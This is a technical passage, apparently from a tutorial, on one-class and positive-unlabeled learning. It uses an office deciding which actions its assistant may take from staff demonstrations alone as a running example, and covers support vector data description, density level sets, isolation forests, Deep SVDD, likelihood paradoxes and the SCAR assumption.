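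### The smallest enclosing ball

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, started from a different picture, with no origin in it. Their method, now known as support vector data description, encloses the positives in the smallest possible ball:

minimize R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here a is the center of the ball, R is its radius, and C sets the penalty for leaving a positive outside. Setting C = 1/(νn) gives ν the same meaning as before.

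Without a kernel or slack, the ball around the three emails is a circle centered at about 6.8 recipients and 3.1 MB, with a radius of 5.2. It excludes the email to 10,000 people, so for this office it is a far better rule than the straight line. But the circle depends on the units. If the office records attachment sizes in kilobytes, the emails are thousands of units apart in size and at most ten apart in recipients. The smallest circle around them then has a radius of about 3,500, and the rule permits a 4.5 MB email to 3,500 people. A Gaussian kernel also uses distances, so its results depend on how the features are scaled too.

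With a Gaussian kernel, the ball and the half-space give the same classifier. The dual problem for the ball is to maximize

Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

under the constraints on α from the earlier dual. Since k(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1, the first sum is just the sum of the weights, which is 1. What remains is to minimize the double sum, and that is the one-class support vector machine's dual, apart from a factor of ½. The acceptance rules match as well. The squared distance from Φ(x) to the center is a constant minus twice the score of x, so being close enough to the center means having a high enough score. Geometrically, the mapped cases lie on a sphere, and a ball and a flat cut can both slice off the same cap. The argument works for any kernel that gives every case the same similarity to itself. A linear kernel doesn't, unless someone first rescales every case to length 1.

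The share of training positives that become support vectors also gives a rough estimate of the false rejection rate. Removing a positive that is not a support vector leaves the solution unchanged, so a machine trained without it would still accept it. Only support vectors can be rejected when left out of training. In their 2001 paper, Tax and Duin trained on 400 handwritten threes, and 11% became support vectors. The trained machine rejected 24 of 200 new threes, or 12%. Some of the rejects looked like reasonable threes, but one was a thirteen that an earlier processing step had failed to split.

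### Density level sets

Suppose that demonstrations come from a probability density p(x), which is higher where demonstrated actions are more common. The density level set at height μ is the set of cases with p(x) ≥ μ. Among all regions that contain a given share of the probability, such as 95%, the level set containing that share has the smallest volume. Replacing part of it with an equally probable region from outside would increase the volume, because the density outside is lower.

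The ν-property fixes how much probability the accepted region holds, but says nothing about its shape, and a region can hold 95% of the probability while sprawling over a great deal of empty space. Whether the machine finds the smallest region was an open question until Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, settled it for Gaussian kernels. They held the strength of the penalty on w at a fixed value λ, which in large samples corresponds to a fixed ν, and let the kernel width shrink as the sample grew. With suitable scaling, the score then converges to

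p(x)/(2λ) where p(x) ≤ 2λ, and 1 everywhere else.

The score is proportional to the density up to 2λ and constant where the density is higher. Thresholding the score below its maximum therefore recovers the set of points whose density exceeds the corresponding value. The kernel width must shrink slowly enough that the number of examples within one width of a typical case keeps increasing as the sample grows.

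When ν = 1, each weight is capped at 1/n, and since the weights must sum to 1, each equals 1/n. The score is then the average similarity to all the positives, which is a standard kernel density estimate, a kind of smoothed histogram. A practical advantage of a smaller ν is that the rule may need to store only a small fraction of the positives.

Convergence can be very slow. For the smoothest densities that Vert and Vert consider, their upper bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(4 + 3d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of features. Halving the bound takes 32 times as many examples with two features, and about 131,000 times as many with ten. The error may shrink much faster on easier data, but the bound gives little reason to expect a good estimate of the level set from a few hundred demonstrations with dozens of features.

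Even a perfect estimate would describe how often staff demonstrate an action, not whether the office permits it. An annual tax filing, demonstrated once among 500 actions, could easily be one of the 25 that the machine may leave outside its boundary. A forbidden action that lies among the common ones stays inside the boundary, and more demonstrations make the machine more likely to accept it.

### Choosing the kernel width

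The width s determines how much an action can differ from a demonstration and still be judged permitted. If the demonstrations are two emails that are identical except that one went to 2 people and the other to 12, each gets a weight of ½ by symmetry.

With s = 10, the threshold is ½(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.68. An email to 7 people is 5 away from both demonstrations and scores e^(−0.25), about 0.78, so the rule accepts it, as it accepts every number of recipients from 2 to 12. With s = 5, the threshold is about 0.51 and the email to 7 people scores only 0.37. The rule then accepts emails to 2 or 12 people, but to no number in between. The rule accepts the email to 7 people only if the width s is above about 6.4, and the two demonstrations are not enough to determine whether that email should be permitted.

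As the width approaches zero, the similarity between any two different demonstrations becomes practically 0. If all 500 demonstrations are different, every weight becomes 1/500 and the rule accepts little besides exact copies, which is again "permit only what staff have demonstrated". The ν-property still holds, with 500 support vectors (at least 25 are required) and no outliers (at most 25 are allowed), even though the rule blocks nearly every new action.

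When the width s is very large, the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/s², and the boundary becomes a single sphere in the original feature space. Tax and Duin plotted this for a banana-shaped set of points, where the sphere also encloses the empty hollow of the banana.

If negatives were available, one could choose a width between these extremes by trying several and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors. Without negatives, people set the width by other means. *Using A One-Class SVM To Optimize Transit Detection* (2024), an application in astronomy, sets s² to the number of features times the variance of the data, with ν = 0.05. If the features are rescaled to the same mean and variance, two randomly chosen positives are then typically about √2 widths apart, which gives a similarity of about 0.14. That is a sensible order of magnitude, but the rule uses only the spread of the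 positives and ignores their shape, so it would give the same width for a banana-shaped cluster and a round one with the same variance.

In *Peak Criterion for Choosing Gaussian Kernel Bandwidth in Support Vector Data Description*, Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016) train at many kernel widths and record the optimal value of the objective at each. They plot these values against width and pick the width at which the curve's slope reaches its first peak or trough. This is a heuristic based on the observation that good boundaries tend to appear near that width, and it gives no guarantee about either kind of error.

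Held-out positives allow a more principled choice of kernel width. For each width, *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* measures how much volume the rule needs to cover a given share of positives that it did not train on. A rule that memorizes its training data needs a large volume, because its threshold has to drop a long way before it covers new cases. Measuring the volume is practical only with few features.

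Tax and Duin faced this difficulty in their 2001 paper. They scattered artificial outliers evenly through a ball around the positives and chose s and ν together to keep down both the share of positives that became support vectors and the share of artificial outliers that the rule accepted. In a space with many features, though, almost all the volume of such a ball lies away from the data. Making every side of a box 10% longer multiplies its volume by 2.6 in 10 dimensions and by about 4.2 million in 160.

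The test used images made of two textures. The training set was 400 small patches of one texture, and the other texture supplied the negatives. With 160 features, almost none of the 100,000 artificial outliers fell inside the boundary, so nothing penalized a large width. The resulting rule rejected 5% of the positives and accepted 42% of the real negatives. Cutting the features to 12 made the volume measurable, and the rule then rejected 6.5% of the positives and accepted 16% of the real negatives.

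The method failed on another image, where the rule accepted 99% of the real negatives. Only the real negatives revealed this failure, since the rule rejected just 8% of the positives and accepted just 10% of the artificial outliers. The positive texture consisted of straws, and the negative texture of shorter pieces of the same straws. In the feature space, the negatives formed a tight cluster inside the positives, so the machine scored them as better examples of the category than the positives.

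*Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification* (2025) describes tuning without negatives as a common challenge, and avoids it by assuming that at least a few negatives are available for cross-validation. An office could do the same by writing down some actions it forbids. But it would then be choosing s and ν to suit the prohibitions that somebody thought of, and the MNIST results show that a rule that blocks nearly every handwritten 1 can still do badly on 2s.

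## What other one-class methods assume about the missing negatives

Tax and Duin tuned their method with artificial outliers scattered evenly through a ball, which was a guess about where negatives lie. Other one-class methods also rely on such a guess, usually without stating it. It is easiest to see in methods that set a threshold on density.

### The background distribution

Let p(x) be the density of the positives and b(x) the density of a background distribution. A general level set accepts x when p(x)/b(x) > t, for some threshold t. If b is constant, this is an ordinary threshold on p(x).

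Now imagine a two-class problem in which each case comes from the positives with probability 1/(1 + t) and from the background with probability t/(1 + t). By Bayes' rule, the chance that x came from the positives is

p(x) / (p(x) + t·b(x)),

which exceeds ½ exactly when p(x)/b(x) > t. The best classifier for this problem therefore accepts exactly the level set. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, proved this equivalence and pointed out that many popular density methods silently take b to be uniform. Anyone who uses one is in effect training against negatives spread evenly over the feature space.

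Suppose an office sorts emails into three bands by number of recipients and sets t = 1. The table compares the office's demonstrations with two backgrounds, one spread evenly over the number of recipients and the other spread evenly over the logarithm of that number.

| Recipients | Demonstrations | Even over the number | Ratio | Even over the logarithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 25% | 1% | 25 | 33% | 0.75 |
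| 11–100 | 40% | 9% | 4.4 | 33% | 1.2 |
| 101–1,000 | 35% | 90% | 0.39 | 33% | 1.05 |

The rule blocks mass mailings with the first background. With the second, it permits mass mailings and blocks emails to ten people or fewer. Rescaling the feature can also switch the rule. A method that assumes a uniform background gives the first rule if the office records the number of recipients, and the second if it records the logarithm of that number.

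*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that for any continuous density that is positive everywhere, a reversible change of features can give the cases almost any densities one likes. The change loses no information, so it shouldn't affect which actions are permitted, but it can reverse a density ranking even when the density model is perfect. The ratio p(x)/b(x) stays the same because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor, but using the ratio requires specifying b.

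Stating b makes it possible to draw artificial negatives from it, train an ordinary two-class classifier, and estimate its errors. Steinwart and colleagues did this with 11,664 hourly records of one computer's network traffic, collected over 16 months, and a uniform background. Their classifier had much lower error than the one-class support vector machine at nearly every threshold. They note that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class machine, which doesn't use a background. The errors were also measured on artificial negatives, not real intrusions, and the team warns that a rule that does very well against b can still do very poorly against the negatives that matter.

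### Distance to the nearest positives

A nearest-neighbor detector stores the positives and scores a new case by its distance to the k-th closest one. It rejects the case if the distance is above a threshold. A short distance means that k positives lie in a small ball around the case, so the score gives a rough estimate of the density of positives there. Using a single threshold on that density again assumes that the negatives are spread uniformly.

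The value of k sets how many nearby demonstrations an action needs to be permitted. With k = 1, a single demonstration of an annual tax filing is enough to permit similar filings, but so is a single mistaken demonstration to permit similar mistakes. With k = 5, the detector would probably block both.

Distances also depend on which features the data includes. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, warn that noisy or irrelevant features, and features with a large range of values, can dominate distances and mask anomalies. Suppose 50 features, each rescaled to a variance of 1, describe an email's formatting, and one more is 1 if any recipient works outside the company and 0 otherwise. Two randomly chosen internal emails are typically about 10 apart, and adding an outside recipient to one of them raises that distance to only about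 10.05.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest is a collection of random trees. To build each tree, the algorithm picks a feature at random, cuts the sample at a random point between that feature's smallest and largest values, and repeats on each part until every positive is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A new case's score is the number of cuts it passes through, averaged over the trees. The rule rejects cases with low scores, since a case in a sparse region takes few cuts to isolate.

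If the demonstrations are emails to 2, 5 and 12 people and the only feature is the number of recipients, the first cut falls between 2 and 12. It has a 70% chance of falling above 5, which isolates the email to 12 people. That email takes 1.3 cuts on average to isolate, compared with 1.7 for the email to 2 people and 2 for the email to 5.

An email to 10,000 people also scores 1.3. No cut falls above 12, so this email always follows the same branch as the email to 12 people, and no threshold can separate them. With hundreds of demonstrations, the office could set a threshold that rejects the top of the range, but this would also block the largest emails that staff demonstrated. The forest works best when negatives fall in gaps between the positives, or at the extremes of several features at once.

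Changing megabytes to kilobytes doesn't affect an isolation forest, because the cuts scale with the units, but taking logarithms does. The average number of cuts needed to isolate an email becomes 1.51 for the email to 12 people and 1.49 for the email to 2, so the smallest email is now the most anomalous.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then rebuilds the case from them. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the positives and their rebuilt versions, and the same difference serves as the score for a new case. This method assumes that positives lie close to some low-dimensional surface and negatives lie away from it.

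Suppose every demonstrated email carries 2 MB of photos per recipient. The emails then all lie on a line, and a linear autoencoder that learns this line can reconstruct any of them from one number. An email to 5,000 people with 10,000 MB attached is also on the line, so its reconstruction error is zero, while an email to 5 people with nothing attached has a squared error of 20. Ruff and colleagues list the accurate reconstruction of anomalies as a known weakness of these methods. If the compressed layer is too wide, the network may learn to copy its input, which gives every case an error close to zero.

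### Deep SVDD

Deep support vector data description, or Deep SVDD, replaces the fixed kernel of the earlier method with a neural network G. The network maps each case to a point, and training pulls the positives toward a center c:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ‖G(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖².

Here W stands for all the network's weights, Wₗ for those in layer l, and λ for the strength of the penalty on large weights. The score of a new case is its distance from c.

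This objective has a useless solution. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) explains that a network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input. If that output equals c, the loss and every score are zero. This is the "permit everything" solution again, which researchers call hypersphere collapse.

Designers usually guard against collapse by restricting the network. They fix c in advance, away from the output of a network whose weights are all zero, and remove the bias terms, which are constants the network could otherwise set to produce c for every input. They also avoid activation functions that level off, since a unit stuck at its maximum acts like a constant. Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, instead add penalties that discourage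 collapse and adjust their strength during training.

These guards prevent total collapse, but partial collapse can still occur. If every demonstrated email stays inside the company, the feature for outside recipients is always 0. The data then have no effect on that feature's weights, and the penalty on large weights shrinks them toward zero. The trained network may give an email to strangers almost the same score as an identical one to colleagues.

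### When foreign data look more likely

Deep generative models are neural networks that learn to produce new examples like their training data, and many of them also estimate a density for complicated data such as images. In 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that using these models to reject cases with low likelihood can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on new CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of house numbers. Glow gave the house numbers higher likelihoods on average. They averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood, and the new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464. Two other types of model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods, and averaging five Glow models didn't help.

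Their explanation was that the house-number images "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Their pixel values have similar averages to CIFAR-10's but vary less, so the images fall nearer the middle of the distribution, where density is high. Graying images to reduce their variance raised their likelihood.

A region of high density can contain very little data. A 32 × 32 color image consists of 3,072 numbers. A standard normal distribution with that many dimensions is densest at its center, but practically all samples from it land about 55 units away. Typicality tests therefore reject cases with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that simple images lie near lower-dimensional surfaces, where a model can assign very high density but almost no total probability.

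Likelihood also correlates with how easily an image compresses. Some methods correct for this by dividing the likelihood by a second density that captures simplicity, which amounts to choosing a background distribution. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reviews several such ratios.

These corrections have had mixed results. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random negative as more anomalous than a random positive, so guessing scores 0.5. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) collects results for several detectors. When the positives are CIFAR-10 images and the negatives are house numbers, a typicality test scores 0.870 and one likelihood ratio scores 0.064. When the negatives come from CIFAR-100,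 which contains similar photographs of other objects, the typicality test scores only 0.548.

A better density model may not help either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example with positives from a normal distribution centered at 0 and negatives from one centered at 2, both with variance 1. The correct model has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it gives −2 and 2 the same density. A model centered far below 0 fits the positives badly, but its AUROC is about 0.92, because its density falls steadily toward the negatives. No one could know to choose this wrong model over others from the positives alone.

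*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) corrects the likelihood ordering by adding more noise to inputs that are less similar to a stored set of positives. The correction works even when the model receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of its effect comes from the comparison with stored positives.

### Borrowing outliers from elsewhere

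Outlier exposure makes the background explicit by training on a large collection of other data as if it were negative. The collection might be stock images from the internet for photographs, or Wikipedia for text. Nalisnick and colleagues note that Hendrycks and others reduced the CIFAR-10 problem this way.

Ruff and colleagues point out that the borrowed data may contain positives and may not resemble the negatives that turn up in use. If an office borrowed emails from other companies, most would be emails that it also permits. If it borrowed encyclopedia articles, the classifier could learn to tell emails from articles, which wouldn't help it recognize a forbidden email. The benefit depends on which outliers one borrows, as it did with the extra digits that Dhar and Cherkassky added. A pool of the assistant's own candidate actions would contain the kind of action the classifier has to judge,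 though the permitted actions in the pool would need separate treatment.

### Benchmarks and pretrained features

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, compared 15 detectors on 47 datasets of tabular records. They trained each detector on half of the positives and tested it on the other half and all the negatives. Their own method passes each case through a single layer of untrained random weights. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the positives' average, which is the distance relative to how much the positives vary in each direction.

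| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random features with Mahalanobis distance | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbor (DTE-NP) | 86.3% |
| Kernel density estimate | 84.2% |
| Autoencoder | 82.9% |
| Isolation forest | 79.8% |
| One-class support vector machine | 79.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.8% |

The top three rows differ too little to establish that the random features are better, and the best detector varies by dataset. Still, Deep SVDD, which trains a network specifically for this task, does worse than an untrained network. These averages also depend on the negatives in the 47 datasets, so they are weak evidence about which detector an office should choose.

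Features from large pretrained models have made more difference than the choice of detector, at least for images and text. Barkley and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, without using class labels or retraining it. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the largest version they tested scored 0.983, compared with 0.091 for the likelihood of a diffusion model. On a harder set of images, the average gap between the Mahalanobis distance and a more elaborate detector using the same features was 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 model and 0.005 with the largest.

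The results for text are closer to the office's problem. The task on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, is to spot those outside the supported categories. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.791 with features from BERT, an older language model, and 0.903 with features from Qwen3-4B. *Text-ADBench* (2025) likewise found that deep detectors had no advantage over simpler ones on language-model features, and that nearest neighbor was best on average.

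A plausible reason is that pretraining supplies some of the missing assumption about negatives. It places cases with different meanings far apart, which makes a simple distance more informative. But the differences that pretraining emphasizes may not be the ones that matter for the task. In *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark of battery-electrode images, switching to DINOv3 features improved all four detectors tested, but a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one class misclassified about 60% to 68% of the other.

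Some negatives consist entirely of parts that look normal. *Flownomaly* (2026), which also uses pretrained image features, reports a test image of a cable with two wires swapped. Each stretch of wire looked like those in the training images, so the detector marked nothing as wrong. Similarly, an agent may be allowed to share a file and to email a colleague, but not to send that file to that colleague, because the colleague isn't allowed to see it.

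## How unlabeled data help when positives are labeled at random

An unlabeled log of an assistant's candidate actions mixes permitted and forbidden ones, but it shows how often each action comes up. Suppose that posting to the company's public website makes up 5% of all cases. If the office permits posting, then posting makes up at least 5% of the permitted cases, and the chance that 150 demonstrations chosen at random from those cases all miss it is at most 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05%. So if no demonstration includes posting, the office almost certainly forbids it. Demonstrations alone could not support that conclusion, because a missing action might just be rare.

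### From label scores to probabilities

The inference depends on the SCAR assumption, that every positive has the same chance of being labeled whatever its features:

P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c for every x.

SCAR would hold for the office if the 150 demonstrations were a random sample of the 600 permitted actions, but not if staff had skipped the tedious actions. Bekker and Davis consider the assumption often reasonable in the two-sample setting, and say it is popular because it reduces PU learning to ordinary two-class classification. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still describes it as standard.

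Elkan and Noto showed how the reduction works. Only positives carry labels, so a case with features x is labeled only if it is positive and the labeling picks it out:

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c P(y = 1 | x).

The left-hand side involves only labels, which the office can see, so the office can estimate it by training an ordinary classifier to tell labeled cases from unlabeled ones. Dividing the classifier's output by c gives the probability that a case is positive.

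Suppose the 1,000 actions in the office's pool include 100 requests to share a file with a colleague and 100 to share one with an outsider. Requests within each group have the same recorded features. As before, c is 0.25.

| | Sharing with a colleague | Sharing with an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the pool | 100 | 100 |
| Permitted | 80 | 20 |
| Demonstrated | 20 | 5 |
| Score, P(s = 1 \| x) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
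| Score divided by c | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With the usual cutoff of 0.5, even a classifier that estimates these scores perfectly would reject every action in the pool. No score can exceed c, because an action that is certain to be permitted still has only a 25% chance of being labeled. The correct cutoff is 0.5c, or 0.125, which accepts sharing with colleagues and rejects sharing with outsiders.

If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the office should accept an action only when its probability of being permitted is above 10/11. The cutoff on the score is then 0.25 × 10/11, or about 0.227, and both kinds of sharing score below it.

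### What survives without c

Dividing all the scores by c doesn't change their order, so an office that only wants to rank actions from most to least likely to be permitted can use the raw scores without estimating c.

A yes-or-no decision, however, depends on c. If c were 0.5, a score of 0.20 would mean a 40% chance of being permitted, and the office should reject the action it accepted above. The scores alone don't determine c, so the office has to estimate it or get it from somewhere else.

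A cutoff that targets a given false rejection rate can be set without knowing c. Under SCAR the demonstrations are typical of all permitted actions, so if 95% of held-out demonstrations score above a cutoff, about 95% of permitted actions do too. The false rejection rate is then about 5%, but the false acceptance rate is still unknown because it depends on π. Suppose the cutoff accepts 70% of all cases. If π is 0.6, permitted actions make up 57 of those 70 percentage points and forbidden actions make up the other 13. If π is 0.7, forbidden actions make up only 3.5.

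Dividing by c also magnifies errors in the scores. When c is 0.25, an error of 0.02 in a score becomes an error of 0.08 in the probability, and when c is 0.01, an error of 0.002 becomes 0.2. The scores must therefore be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of cases with a score of 0.20 are labeled. Elkan and Noto say that logistic regression usually gives calibrated scores, while scores from support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers need correction afterward.

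This form of the identity also assumes the one-sample setting. If the office had collected its 150 demonstrations separately from a pool of 1,000, then P(y = 1 | x) would be proportional to the *odds* that a case is labeled, and the constant would be 150/(1,000 × 0.6), again 0.25. An action with an 80% chance of being permitted would have odds of 0.2, or a score of 0.167. Dividing that score by 0.25 would give 67% instead of 80%. The scores would still rank actions correctly, because odds and probabilities rise together.

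### A second use of the identity, and a test

An action that nobody demonstrated is a little less likely to be permitted than its features suggest, since some of the permitted ones have left the pool. Of the 100 requests to share with a colleague, 80 have no label, and 60 of those are permitted. In general, if a group of identical cases has the score g, an unlabeled case in that group is positive with probability

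(1/c − 1) × g/(1 − g),

which here gives 3 × 0.20/0.80, or 0.75. Elkan and Noto used this as a weight. Each unlabeled case enters a second round of training twice, here as a positive with weight 0.75 and as a negative with weight 0.25.

They tested both methods on their protein records, using 2,453 labeled positives and the hand-checked pool. They measured F1, which combines the share of positives that a classifier finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. A support vector machine trained on the true classes scored 0.947, weighting scored 0.942, and dividing by c scored 0.931. The best earlier method, which searched for a suitable penalty on unlabeled cases, scored 0.928 and trained 621 support vector machines, while the new methods trained one or two. If an expert tolerates 100 false acceptances, the weighting method misses 7.6% of the positives and the earlier method misses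 9.6%.

This was an easy test, though, because about 88% of the positives had labels. The correct cutoff on the score was therefore 0.44, close to the uncorrected cutoff of 0.5. The correction matters far more when the label frequency is 25%. The procedure is still used as a baseline. For example, *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) runs it with a neural network and estimates c as the average score of the labeled positives, a shortcut that requires further assumptions.

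### Covering the fewest unlabeled cases

Using the identity requires a good estimate of P(s = 1 | x), and the identity doesn't show how much data that estimate takes. Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee for a rule suggested by their error formula. Among the hypotheses that accept every labeled positive, the rule chooses the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled cases, so it needs neither probabilities nor c.

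With both errors measured as shares of all cases, that formula rearranges to

false acceptances − false rejections = P(accept) − π.

Suppose the office's true rule is in the hypothesis class. It accepts every demonstration, so it is one of the candidates, and it covers about a fraction π of a large pool. The chosen hypothesis covers no more of the pool than the true rule does. Its P(accept) is therefore at most about π, and its false acceptances can't exceed its false rejections by more than sampling error.

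The demonstrations keep false rejections down. A hypothesis that rejects more than a small share of the permitted cases will probably reject at least one of many random demonstrations, which eliminates it. If the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension, enough demonstrations will probably eliminate every such hypothesis. Both errors are then small, even though the learner has never seen a confirmed negative and doesn't know π.

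The hypothesis class must be limited in some way. If every possible set of actions were a hypothesis, the one that covered all the demonstrated actions and the fewest unlabeled cases would be just the list of demonstrated actions.

In the example of two offices with 1,000 points on a circle, half-planes were unlearnable from demonstrations alone because 50 demonstrations look the same whether the office permits every point or forbids a single point x that makes up half of all cases. The offices differ in a pool of 100 unlabeled cases, where x appears about 50 times at the second office but any particular point probably doesn't appear at the first. At the second office, the rule picks a half-plane that excludes x and any permitted points between x and the nearest demonstrations on either side.

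At the first office, the rule makes some false rejections because it excludes the one stretch between neighboring demonstrations that contains the most pool cases. The longest gap between 50 random points on a circle averages about 9% of the circle, and with 500 points it averages about 1.4%. The closure rule, by comparison, rejected about 95% of the circle after 50 demonstrations.

The unlabeled pool doesn't help when the learner is choosing among rectangles. Every rectangle that accepts all the demonstrations contains the smallest such rectangle, so the smallest one always covers the fewest unlabeled cases, and the learner can find it from the demonstrations alone.

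The guarantee covers total error, weighted by how often cases arise. If a forbidden action, such as sending the payroll file to a stranger, comes up once in 100,000 cases, it will probably be absent from a pool of a few thousand, and a hypothesis that permits it can easily satisfy the guarantee. For a half-plane or a list of prohibitions, the learner now accepts a useful share of permitted actions, but it can no longer rule out false acceptances as the closure rule does.

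### How many examples of each kind

For a class of VC dimension d, the rule has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations and the number of unlabeled cases are each at least a constant times

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* gives a new proof of this bound and shows that it cannot be improved, apart from the factor ln(1/ε). When d is at least 2, every learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε demonstrations, however large the pool is.

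The website example shows why a larger unlabeled pool can't replace demonstrations. Suppose that one action, known to be permitted, makes up 95% of cases and posting to the website makes up the rest. A pool of a million cases would give a precise estimate of how often posting occurs, but wouldn't show whether the office permits it. Only a demonstration could show that, and if the office does permit posting, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 demonstrations would include it.

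The number of unlabeled cases needed depends on a different property of the class, which the paper calls the claw number. It is the largest number h for which there are arbitrarily large sets of points where the class can reject any h points and accept the rest. The class of office rules that forbid at most 20 actions and permit everything else has a claw number of 20, provided there are enough possible actions. Half-planes have a claw number of 1, because a line can separate any single point on a circle from the others, but no large set of points lets a line separate every possible pair from the rest.

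If the claw number h is at least 1, every learner needs a pool of order (h + ln(1/δ))/ε, however many demonstrations it has. The proof uses a case with h forbidden actions and an enormous number of permitted ones, where each permitted action is so rare that the demonstrations miss nearly all of them. A learner can then identify a forbidden action only if that action appears in the pool, and a pool that is too small will miss many of the forbidden actions.

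A class with a claw number of 0 can be learned from positives alone. Lists of at most 20 *permitted* actions form such a class. Its VC dimension is 20, the same as for the lists of prohibitions, so learning either kind of list takes a similar number of demonstrations, but only learning prohibitions also requires a pool of unlabeled data.

The office may also be able to choose which actions to ask about. In the coin-flip model of Mansouri and colleagues, every permitted action has the same chance of being confirmed, so SCAR holds again. If π is known, the learner first discards the hypotheses that accept noticeably more than a fraction π of the pool. It then queries only actions on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. It drops any hypothesis that rejects a confirmed action, but eliminates none when a request gets no answer.

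For many smooth problems, the number of requests then grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/ε, while the number of random demonstrations needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. The number of requests is also inversely proportional to the chance of an answer. If π is unknown, the learner starts with a high upper limit for it and lowers the limit whenever answers come back too rarely.

None of these results makes it easy to find the best hypothesis. Liu and colleagues expected the search to be difficult in practice, and used a heuristic instead for their text classifier.

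### When no hypothesis is perfect

Since the circle example, we have assumed that some hypothesis in the class classifies every case correctly. This assumption fails for the file-sharing table, where permitted and forbidden requests have identical features, so any rule based on those features gets some requests wrong.

Without π, the learner can then fail however much data it has. For example, two offices might receive requests that all look the same, with 80% permitted at the first office and 20% at the second. The demonstrations and pools are identical at both offices. "Permit everything" misjudges 20% of requests at the first office and 80% at the second, and the figures are reversed for "forbid everything". Whichever rule the learner chooses, its error at one of the offices is four times the lowest possible.

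*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* proves that the general factor is the larger of π and 1 − π divided by the smaller. It also gives a learner that stays within about that factor of the best hypothesis without knowing π. The factor is a tolerable 1.5 at π = 0.6, but 19 at π = 0.95. A learner that knows π can get arbitrarily close to the best hypothesis, but both samples must grow roughly as 1/ε². Halving ε then takes about four times as much data, compared with a little more than twice as much when a perfect hypothesis exists.

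In the noisy case, Liu and colleagues had the user choose what share of positives to accept, say 95%, and then looked for the hypothesis that accepts that share and the fewest unlabeled cases. They conceded that it is hard to choose a good share.

### Pools that come from somewhere else

So far, we have assumed that the unlabeled pool is a fair sample of the cases the classifier will face, but often it isn't. A hospital might have confirmed diagnoses from its own specialist program and unlabeled records from the whole country. An office that has just installed its assistant might have to use another company's log.

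Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, ask only that the pool cover the true distribution. For every set S of cases,

share of S in real use ≤ (1/σ) × (share of S in the pool)^(1/q),

for known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q ≥ 1. If half the pool is a fair sample and the other half is junk, this holds with σ = ½ and q = 1, because every kind of case is at least half as common in the pool as in real use. A larger q allows thinner coverage of rare cases. The demonstrations must still be a random sample of the permitted cases in real use.

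Under this assumption, choosing the hypothesis that covers the fewest unlabeled cases can fail. An example adapted from the paper has an assistant that books meetings, with hypotheses of the form "not before some hour" or "not after some hour". The demonstrations are spread evenly from 9:00 to 17:00, and the borrowed pool is spread evenly from 5:00 to 21:00. Two offices fit these data:

- The first gets requests from 5:00 to 17:00 and forbids meetings before 9:00.
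- The second gets requests from 9:00 to 21:00 and forbids meetings after 17:00.

"Not before 9:00" and "not after 17:00" each cover three quarters of the pool, so the rule may pick either. If it picks "not before 9:00" and the office is the second one, it accepts every evening meeting, a third of all requests. No single hypothesis in the class works for both offices. Treating the whole pool as negative and minimizing errors doesn't solve the problem either, because the pool's extra cases can change which hypothesis makes the fewest errors.

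The solution is to repeat the search. Lee and colleagues call one search "pessimistic" empirical risk minimization, since it accepts as little of the pool as the demonstrations allow. Their algorithm then does the following:

1. Remove from the pool every case that the chosen hypothesis rejects.
2. Search again, using the same demonstrations and what is left of the pool.
3. After a set number of rounds, accept only the cases that every chosen hypothesis accepts.

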